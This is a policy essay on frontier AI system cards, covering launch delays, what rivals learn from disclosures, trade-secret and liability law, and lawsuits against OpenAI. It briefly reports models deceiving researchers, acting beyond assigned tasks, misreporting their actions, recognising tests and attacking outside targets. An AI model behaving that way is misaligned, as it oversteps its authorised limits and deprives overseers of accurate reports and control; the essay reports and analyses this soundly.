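OpenAI has moved its launch dates several times for safety reasons. In July 2025 it postponed a model due the following week. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Sam Altman wanted more time for safety tests and set no new date. Anyone could have downloaded and kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn it later if the tests had missed something.

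In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and expanded its safety testing because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest capability threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Apollo still had only three days with Astra. It tested a near-final version that may not have existed much earlier, so the slower schedule may have given more time only to OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI could have waited another two weeks once that version was ready. Delaying a launch evidently doesn't help outside testers unless the developer reserves some of the extra time for them.

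The strongest example came the following month, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had reportedly planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In internal tests, however, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *OpenAI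 Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*), when a company would normally want a new model to show.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a launch when its own tests go badly enough. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel this one. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, and OpenAI already had a strong product to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. Cancelling would have been harder if the problem had been a danger to the public that customers would never notice, or if a rival had just taken the lead.

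All three decisions were about whether a model was safe to release, not whether its documentation was ready. Developers have sometimes released models before the documentation was finished, as Google and OpenAI both did in early 2025. So staff may be telling the truth when they say they had no time to finish a card, even though the executives who set the release date could have given them more. Delaying a release by a few weeks would be a far smaller sacrifice than cancelling a model, and it would also let outside testers finish experiments like the UK institute's.

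## What can a rival learn from a system card?

A developer with plenty of time might still leave information out of a system card to keep it from competitors. How good a reason that is depends on the information. Details of how a company built a leading model would be very valuable to its competitors. But a developer can describe a model's dangers without explaining how to build it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and most of the other information in a system card is of little use to a rival.

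### How much each kind of content is worth

The most valuable facts for a rival are about a model's architecture (its internal design), the computing power used to train it and its training data. If a rival learns that a certain kind of data made a model much better at coding, it can collect similar data and skip the experiments that led to the discovery. The total computing power is less useful, because a rival mostly learns from it how much to spend. Readers of a safety document need little of this. They may want to know whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, for example, but not the full list of sources.

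Training methods are valuable to rivals and hard to keep out of a system card, because some of them are safety methods. Suppose a developer finds a way of rewarding its model that makes the model deceive people less. That is important safety information, but a rival could use it to build a more reliable product. The developer can report the improvement without describing the method, but readers will then find it harder to judge whether the improvement will last.

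Capability scores lose most of their secrecy on launch day, since a rival can buy access to the model and run the same benchmarks. Results on dangerous capabilities are harder to reproduce, but knowing that a competitor's model could help a novice make a pathogen doesn't help anyone build a better model. Results on the automation of AI research are the exception. If they show that a model speeds up a company's research, rivals also learn how large the company's lead is and perhaps which uses of AI are working. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting so much of METR's October 2026 assessment.

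A rival could copy a safeguard's design. The developer would lose a small advantage, but the rival's model would be safer. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to keep the details private. Rivals can also learn from disclosed failures. After Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters, any other developer could check its own contractor platforms for the same mistake. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider a card's section on known weaknesses perhaps the most useful part for customers. So some of the content most worth publishing reveals few secrets, although it may embarrass the developer.

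Hints about unreleased models are valuable to rivals, but only briefly. A company that knows a stronger model is coming next month may bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Anthropic could mention Model 2 in its August risk report with little competitive harm because it had no plans to release the model. For a model that is about to launch, the delay of a few months that Greenblatt suggested would protect most of what the developer wants to hide.

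### What a competitor could use in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra contains several of these kinds of information. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful some of the card's findings would be to a rival.

| What OpenAI disclosed | Use to a rival |
|---|---|
| How much chip time one part of the automated search for jailbreaks used | Some: it indicates how much computing power OpenAI thinks this work deserves |
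| How long Astra took to develop a working attack on a web browser | Little: it is a figure to compare with the rival's own model |
| Astra falsified data far less often than an older model | Little, without knowing what caused the improvement |
| Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested | Some: it is a warning to check whether the rival's own tests are as easy to recognise |
| Astra attacked outside targets much less often under more explicit rules | Some: clearer rules may be a cheap safeguard |
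| How long Apollo Research had the model | None |

The result on clearer rules is probably the easiest to act on. If it holds up, a rival could cut this kind of misbehaviour to about a thirtieth just by rewriting its instructions. But this would make the rival's model safer without making it more capable, and the rival might well have tried it anyway.

The figures don't explain how OpenAI made Astra so much less likely to falsify data, which a competitor would much rather know. Someone who read every OpenAI card closely could piece together some of the company's research priorities. Fear of rivals might therefore justify removing a few sentences from a card like this one, but it couldn't justify a thin card.

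### What companies withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a broader check, because it covers both how companies build their models and how they test them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

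The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

Transparency scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators. That edition also added new companies. However, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

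Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Fear of rivals explains well why they withhold details of training data and computing power. It partly explains why they withhold usage figures, since these could show a competitor which customers to pursue.

Protecting secrets from rivals is a less convincing explanation for why no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Training on the test questions inflates a model's score, so anyone comparing models needs this information. It would tell a rival very little about how to build a better model, but it could show that an impressive score was inflated. The overlap is also difficult to measure with so much data, so embarrassment may not be the only reason companies don't report it.

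The 2024 results also fit the competitive explanation poorly. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers' scores averaged 34% on training data and 31% on measures to reduce risk. If companies were mainly protecting secrets from rivals, we would expect them to be much more open about risk reduction than about data.

### Whether rivals already know

Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, which makes it easier to share. They also argue that developers lose little by publishing what rivals already know. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the second argument some support. In its first edition, no company satisfied more than 54 of the 100 indicators, but 82 were satisfied by at least one company, so most kinds of information could be published by someone. However, IBM's data sources don't reveal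 what OpenAI used, and IBM may have fewer secrets that a frontier developer would want. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, and in the index such companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models.

Anthropic and OpenAI make a better comparison because they compete directly. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on every indicator that OpenAI did, except those on rewards for finding flaws in a company's AI and policies on deleting data. Anthropic also disclosed enough on some indicators where OpenAI did not. Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history, though it might have grown even faster if it had disclosed less. OpenAI would still have trouble arguing that matching those disclosures would seriously harm its business.

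The California argument is most persuasive for safety testing. Rivals probably know a good deal about each other's testing, because METR and Apollo Research work with several developers, employees move between companies, and anyone can experiment with a released model. The argument is weakest for training data and methods, where small details can be worth a lot. A developer also can't be certain what its rivals know, so a cautious lawyer may treat almost everything as a secret.

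### Whether published work has helped rivals

Published research has helped competitors. Google researchers described the transformer, the basic design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Safety research can have the same effect. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about what AI companies leave unpublished, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots commercially successful.

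The essay summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company was particularly wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. The second concern is about reputation and has little to do with trade secrets. Google was also late to publish the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, but the reported limits applied to research papers, so they aren't evidence that fear of rivals delayed the card.

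None of these cases concerns a system card, and there is no well-known example of a rival gaining an advantage from something in a developer's safety documentation. The lack of examples isn't conclusive, since a company that copied an idea from a rival's card would have no reason to announce it. But developers have published long cards since 2023, and a seriously damaging disclosure would probably have become known by now.

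Self-driving cars are the closest parallel. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why companies were reluctant to share crash data. The people they interviewed saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". Some also feared that the data would reveal how their software worked. Raw crash data is more like the full transcripts of an AI model's tests than the summary in a system card, so developers have a better commercial reason to withhold the transcripts than the summary.

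### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The main court case about AI trade secrets also concerns training data rather than safety. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether they contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

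xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general in December 2025. It argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's complaint that the statute "hands competitors a roadmap". xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

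*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains the legal reasoning. Information is a trade secret only if it is secret and is valuable because it is secret. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without compensation. xAI argues that California is taking its property outright or, failing that, regulating it so heavily that the effect is the same. To decide the second claim, a court would weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

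Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would give away much. A company with a new rule for filtering data, for example, could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries. LawAI, the research institute that published Hattingh's analysis, adds that if California accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to show why its own would reveal more. Hattingh concedes that the law is harder to defend where it covers models released since 2022, because a company can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of California.

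On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the case continues.

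A victory for xAI on trade secrets would probably not endanger laws about system cards. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their transparency reports. Hattingh also expects safety laws to be easier to defend, because the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing the sources of training data. xAI's free-speech claim is a greater threat. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on that claim could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, though opponents of the lawsuit think xAI will probably lose.

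A drawback of the exemption in SB 53 is that the developer first decides what counts as a trade secret. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* lists the exemption among the changes that weakened the bill. An article in Lawfare warned that exemptions like this could lead companies to expect protection for any trade secret, however serious the danger, and that this expectation would help them challenge stricter laws later. It proposed a public-interest exception to limit what companies can withhold.

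### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Secrecy can also leave other companies' models more dangerous than they need to be. If one developer finds a cheap way to stop models from tampering with their tests and doesn't share it, its rivals may release models that still do so. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" when the motive is commercial. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to have an advantage if regulation becomes stricter. It might also hide a method that works but is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

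The essay concludes with confidence that frontier developers keep some safety research private, but gives only tentative explanations. Publishing takes time, and some results would help attackers, but the evidence about motives is mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving OpenAI that most of its safety work was unpublished, whereas Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its work on existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. However, Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, reported resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly permissive publication policy, but said that not everything was worth the effort of publishing.

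Keeping safety methods secret could help in one way. Each company would have to build its own safety team, which may then understand the methods it uses better than if it had borrowed them. But with so few specialists, having several teams solve the same problem seems wasteful.

System cards can reduce this waste a little. A developer can use a paragraph of a card to describe useful safety engineering that is too minor for a research paper. Developers can also share information more privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. From what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods of making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is.

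### Telling evaluators more than the public

One compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and a regulator or evaluator also gets the sensitive evidence. Bommasani and colleagues think companies could give governments commercial secrets at little risk if the governments keep them secure. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in training data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tiered disclosure, as part of a better system for estimating AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice and METR's arrangement with Anthropic already work roughly like this.

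A developer that won't publish its training methods can still show them to a few evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. This answers most of the objection that thorough documentation helps competitors. However, METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who learns at one company that an expensive line of research failed can't forget it when advising the other. Developers may therefore hold back their most valuable secrets even from evaluators.

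Developers with a private channel may also be tempted to use it for embarrassing findings as well as sensitive ones. Letting evaluators comment publicly on what was removed, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, should discourage this. Tiered disclosure also does little to spread safety methods that developers keep to themselves, because a regulator can't pass a method on to other developers without giving away the secret.

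The hardest case is evidence about how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. A developer can usually publish a conclusion and keep the commercially valuable details private, but in this case the conclusion itself is valuable, because rivals can learn from an accurate figure how fast the company is moving. Publishing the figure a few months late would do the developer less harm, but the faster the research is going, the less useful an old figure is to everyone else.

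## Is publishing legally riskier than staying silent?

Protecting trade secrets gives developers little reason to leave safety findings out of a system card, so fear of lawsuits may be a better explanation. Plaintiffs quote safety documents, but they also quote advertisements, interviews and former employees, and a developer that publishes no card can still face a claim that it failed to warn people. Staying silent is clearly safer only when the developer would otherwise publish a promise it may not keep. Withholding test results often only delays the legal problem, which a developer might avoid by never running the test.

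### Four ways a document can matter in court

A safety document can show that the developer knew of a danger, and American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff can win them by proving that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

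Silence is safer here, though by less than it seems. If a lawsuit survives its early stages, each side can demand the other's relevant records through a process called discovery. A jury may then see the private test results anyway, and they will look worse because the company hid them. Ignorance isn't a complete defence either. The California Supreme Court held in a 1991 asbestos case that manufacturers must warn of both the dangers they knew about and those they could have discovered with the best scientific knowledge of the time.

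A document can also protect the developer by serving as a warning, and a developer that stays silent gives up this defence. But a warning has to reach the person at risk, and a teenager using the model is unlikely to read a 200-page system card. The card is a better warning for a business that builds a product on the model, because its engineers may read it and can add safeguards. Even a good warning doesn't necessarily excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer.

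A false statement in safety documentation may be illegal deception. State attorneys general can usually sue over deceptive claims without proving that the claims injured a particular person. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that says nothing avoids this risk, but few companies can sell a product without saying anything about its safety. Partial disclosure can be riskier than either full disclosure or silence, as when a card reports a perfect score without mentioning that the test never went beyond a single question.

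Finally, a plaintiff may try to enforce a promise. A system card is rarely part of a contract, but a court may hold a company liable for negligent undertaking if it took on a protective task, did it carelessly, and so increased the danger or led people to rely on it. Silence is clearly safer here because it creates no promise to break. This gives lawyers a reason to keep safety frameworks vague, since those describe what a company will do, but less reason to remove results from system cards, which mostly describe what it has already done.

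### How the Raine family's lawyers used OpenAI's documents

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April, after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) accuses the company of designing a defective product, failing to warn users and acting negligently.

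The Raines' lawyers found one of their most damaging figures in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Raines sued. The card included GPT-4o's results for comparison. When testers asked for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o responded safely to 100% of single prompts, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The lawyers inferred that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before launch, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

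Testers often choose difficult cases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. But it helped the plaintiffs, and OpenAI could have avoided that by leaving the older model out of the comparison. This is the best available example of a more informative card weakening a developer's legal position.

The same example also shows that the earlier omission created legal risk, because the lawyers accuse OpenAI of creating an illusion of perfect safety and concealing the danger. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in long conversations before launch and published the weakness, the lawyers would have found it harder to accuse the company of concealment but easier to accuse it of launching a model it knew to be unsafe. Fixing the problem was the surest way to avoid both accusations.

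OpenAI gave the lawyers more material on the day the Raines sued, when it wrote on its blog that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Edelson and colleagues call this an admission that OpenAI had known about the flaw and hidden it. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", which leaves open whether it knew before GPT-4o's launch or even before Adam's death.

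Courts often stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. California's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable without being careless. It also may not cover a new test or a blog post. A developer that improves its testing therefore can't be sure a court will keep the new results from the jury in a lawsuit over the old model.

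The complaint relies even more on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. The Model Spec required it to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved the topic from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking extra care. The lawyers could trace each change because OpenAI had published every version.

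A rival with a secret rulebook would have kept this history private until legal discovery. But the published rules also help OpenAI's defence, since they required the model to provide crisis resources and never to encourage self-harm. They may be evidence that the company tried to balance two dangers, because an abrupt refusal can also harm someone in distress. Without a rulebook written before the death, OpenAI would find it harder to prove that it reasoned this way at the time.

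Some of the evidence about what OpenAI knew came from internal records rather than a public document. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the original complaint said that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. A thinner system card wouldn't have removed these records.

### Allegations of rushed testing

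The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. They say Sam Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

Two later complaints, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June 2026, repeat the allegation. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI reduced its safety testing in the days and months before the attack, even though it knew ChatGPT could give advice on violence and weapons.

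These allegations rest largely on press reports and the accounts of current and former employees, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented them by publishing a shorter card, and a longer one might have helped it. The one-week figure seems to refer to the company's internal tests for catastrophic risks, while outside experts appear to have had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months. If OpenAI had published a dated list of who tested which checkpoint, it could now show what happened during that week and before it. An accurate list would only help a developer that had tested properly.

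Plaintiffs in these cases don't have to prove that short testing is unlawful in itself. They would use the short testing to argue that a careful company would have found the danger, but they would still have to show that more testing would have led to a change that prevented the injury. This is hard to prove, especially if the missing test was for biological weapons and the injury came from a conversation about suicide.

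### Safety claims and broken promises

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, with the same lawyers and much of the same text. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar case in June. Among other things, it wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

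The statements at issue are mostly outside system cards. The Florida Attorney General complains about advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a family tamale business but didn't disclose that it makes mistakes. The eight states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on OpenAI's app, among other assurances. If anything, these cases give a lawyer reason to recommend shorter advertisements and a longer system card. A developer that has published a detailed account of its model's weaknesses can at least argue that it didn't hide them, although a court may not accept that a warning in a technical document makes up for a misleading advertisement.

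The states do use some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the company's admissions about an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Disclosure therefore carries a real legal risk, though an incident that affects another company is hard to keep secret for long.

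Promises have also caused OpenAI legal trouble. In 2023 it pledged 20% of its computing power to safety research, but Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, later said his team had struggled to get enough. The states allege that the unkept pledge was part of a false appearance of safety. Leike also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. The Carrier and Lines complaints quote his reply as an assurance that OpenAI failed to honour, and the Lines complaint includes a claim of negligent undertaking.

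Altman's sentence is probably too vague to enforce, since nobody can say exactly what it required. The 20% pledge is much easier to check. A lawyer who compared the two might tell executives to prefer the vague version, because replacing a commitment with a plan or an aspiration lowers the legal risk. That would be bad for the public, because it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

### What judges have decided so far

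Judges have decided very little about the legal effect of safety documents. The first major chatbot case was Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a Florida family sued the company behind Character.AI over their son's death. In May 2025, the judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. As of February 2026, the court in the Raine case hadn't ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a duty, whether its product was defective or whether it caused his death.

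That month, the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group behind many of them, expects its latest suits to be added. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a murder-suicide while a related state case continued. The ruling was about overlap between the courts, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, so it doesn't indicate whether OpenAI was at fault.

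In one lawsuit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal obligation to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this argument, publishing will become less legally risky, because a system card can show that a developer knew its model sometimes helped violent people, but not that it knew about a particular person.

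Anthropic customers sued the company, complaining that it had exaggerated how much they could use Claude under its more expensive subscriptions. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge dismissed part of the case but found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the rest continue. The ruling concerns advertising rather than safety, but a court could treat a specific safety claim in the same way. Whoever writes a card should therefore explain what its numbers mean, as OpenAI did when it added to the GPT-6 Astra card that observing no failures didn't prove the model reliable.

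### What investors can sue over

Investors can also sue over safety statements, even if no user was injured. When a company sells new shares to the public, buyers can sue it over an important misstatement or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's warning about existential risk was in a registration statement.

Publishing can be legally riskier than staying silent under the main US rule against securities fraud. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A listed developer could therefore be safer saying nothing about a test than reporting only the reassuring part of the results, unless another law required it to disclose them.

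However, staying silent can also be legally risky, as Alphabet's experience with Google+, its former social network, shows. In 2018 the company found a flaw that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators, and the company kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw that October. Meanwhile, Alphabet had told investors that the risks it faced hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. A frontier developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its model "could" evade monitoring when the model had already done so.

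### Why liability can discourage testing

The safest legal position may be to have nothing to disclose. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell found that a company has good reason to investigate a danger if it must pay for all the harm it causes, but may have too little reason if courts judge it only by what it knew.

Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $2 million and would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it costs $10 million. If the developer tests, it expects to spend $4 million: $2 million on the test plus a one-in-five chance of paying $10 million for the fix. If it doesn't test, it can either apply the fix just in case, for $10 million, or launch the model unfixed and cause $20 million of harm on average. Testing is therefore best for society.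 The table shows what the developer itself expects to pay under different rules.

| The developer pays for | If it tests | If it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | $4 million | $10 million |
| Harm from dangers it knew about | $4 million | $0 |
| Harm from dangers it knew about or should have found | $4 million | $10 million |

If the developer is liable only for dangers it knows about, it saves $4 million by skipping the test. The law on failure to warn is closer to the last row, but a victim has to prove what a test would have found, which is difficult if nobody ran it. If victims could prove this in only one case in ten, an untested launch would cost the developer $2 million on average, and it would again skip the test. Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, as it could with a biological weapon.

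Requiring disclosure can have a similar effect. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by Shavell and fellow legal economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, compares the two rules when companies can choose whether to investigate their products' risks. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what companies already know, but companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep bad results to themselves.

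In a simple example, models are equally likely to have a safety score of 80 or 20, half of developers test theirs, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If disclosure is voluntary, developers publish the 80s and hide the 20s. Customers can't distinguish a hidden 20 from an untested model, so they pay 40 for any model without a score. A developer that tests is paid 80 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 60, which is 20 more than it would get without testing.

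If the law makes developers publish every result, a missing score must mean that nobody ran the test, and customers will pay 50. A developer that tests gets either 80 or 20, which also averages 50, so it has no commercial reason to pay for the test. It might still test to find and fix problems, but the law weakens its incentive to do so.

Polinsky and Shavell found that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure also matters when companies are liable only for negligence, but not when they must pay for all the harm. A developer that must pay for all the harm gains nothing by hiding a danger from customers, since it will have to compensate them anyway. Full compensation is unrealistic for frontier AI, so the obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure, because a law that requires only disclosure rewards developers for not testing.

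### What lawyers did to cybersecurity investigations

Cybersecurity offers better evidence of how fear of liability changes what companies write down. After a serious breach, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in, and it also hires lawyers. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, the lawyers' influence depends largely on their supposed ability to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. The main protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice, and a related rule that covers material prepared for litigation.

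Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, limited direct communication between investigators and the client, and restricted who could see the conclusions. Some investigators produced no written report at all. A company's own security staff could therefore learn little from an expert investigation the company had paid for.

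The courts encouraged this by looking at how a company had organised its investigation. Schwarcz and colleagues examine factors including whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the investigators, who paid them, what their report contained and who else saw it. A company can improve its position on almost all of these by putting lawyers in charge and sharing less. In 2020, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators.

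Interviews can't establish how often this happens, or how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. But the interviewees were describing their own work, and their behaviour closely fits the legal incentives. Their accounts are stronger evidence than the usual speculation about what an AI company's lawyers might be saying.

A developer could more plausibly put lawyers in charge of investigating an injury or an agent's attack on an outside system than of routine safety tests. It runs those tests to decide whether to launch, which is a business purpose, and its engineers need detailed results to fix the model. After an incident, the public system card might contain a brief account while outside counsel kept the full explanation. Engineers elsewhere in the company might not see that explanation either, and could repeat the mistake.

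*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. This would give companies a reason to write down the findings, apart from any effect on premiums. But unless the law also protected those reports, a company's lawyers might advise it to give the insurer as little as possible.

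### Whether a safe harbour would help

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a company from liability for information it discloses in good faith. The closest precedent is the US Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998. Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers were ready, but the suppliers feared that anything they wrote would be used in a lawsuit.

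Congress dealt with several of the same legal dangers that system cards create. It generally barred plaintiffs from using a company's labelled readiness disclosure to prove that its contents were true, which made an honest admission less dangerous. A company was usually liable for a false statement only if the plaintiff had strong proof that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless. A readiness statement also didn't normally change a contract or warranty, so a company could describe its plans without making new promises.

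The 1998 law protected companies' statements about their computers but didn't excuse the failures themselves. A customer who lost money could still sue using other evidence, and Congress passed a separate law in 1999 to limit those lawsuits. Few serious failures occurred in January 2000, but companies had also spent years and huge sums on repairs, so it is hard to say how much the 1998 law helped.

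The usual objection to immunity, that it removes the incentive to be careful, applies strongly to the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. The bill would shield AI developers from many lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, but not in cases of recklessness or deliberate misconduct. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's specification, and keep both up to date. This large reward for publishing would probably produce more documents. But a developer that disclosed a dangerous flaw and did nothing about it could escape paying for the harm, leaving a patient to sue the doctor.

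A rule like the one from 1998 would be easier to justify. A court could bar plaintiffs from using a published card to prove that the developer knew of a danger, but still let them obtain the underlying test results and sue over the harm, so the developer would still have good reason to fix the flaw. The developer would lose the protection if it knowingly misled readers, and a legislature could also require it to run certain tests and publish by launch day to qualify.

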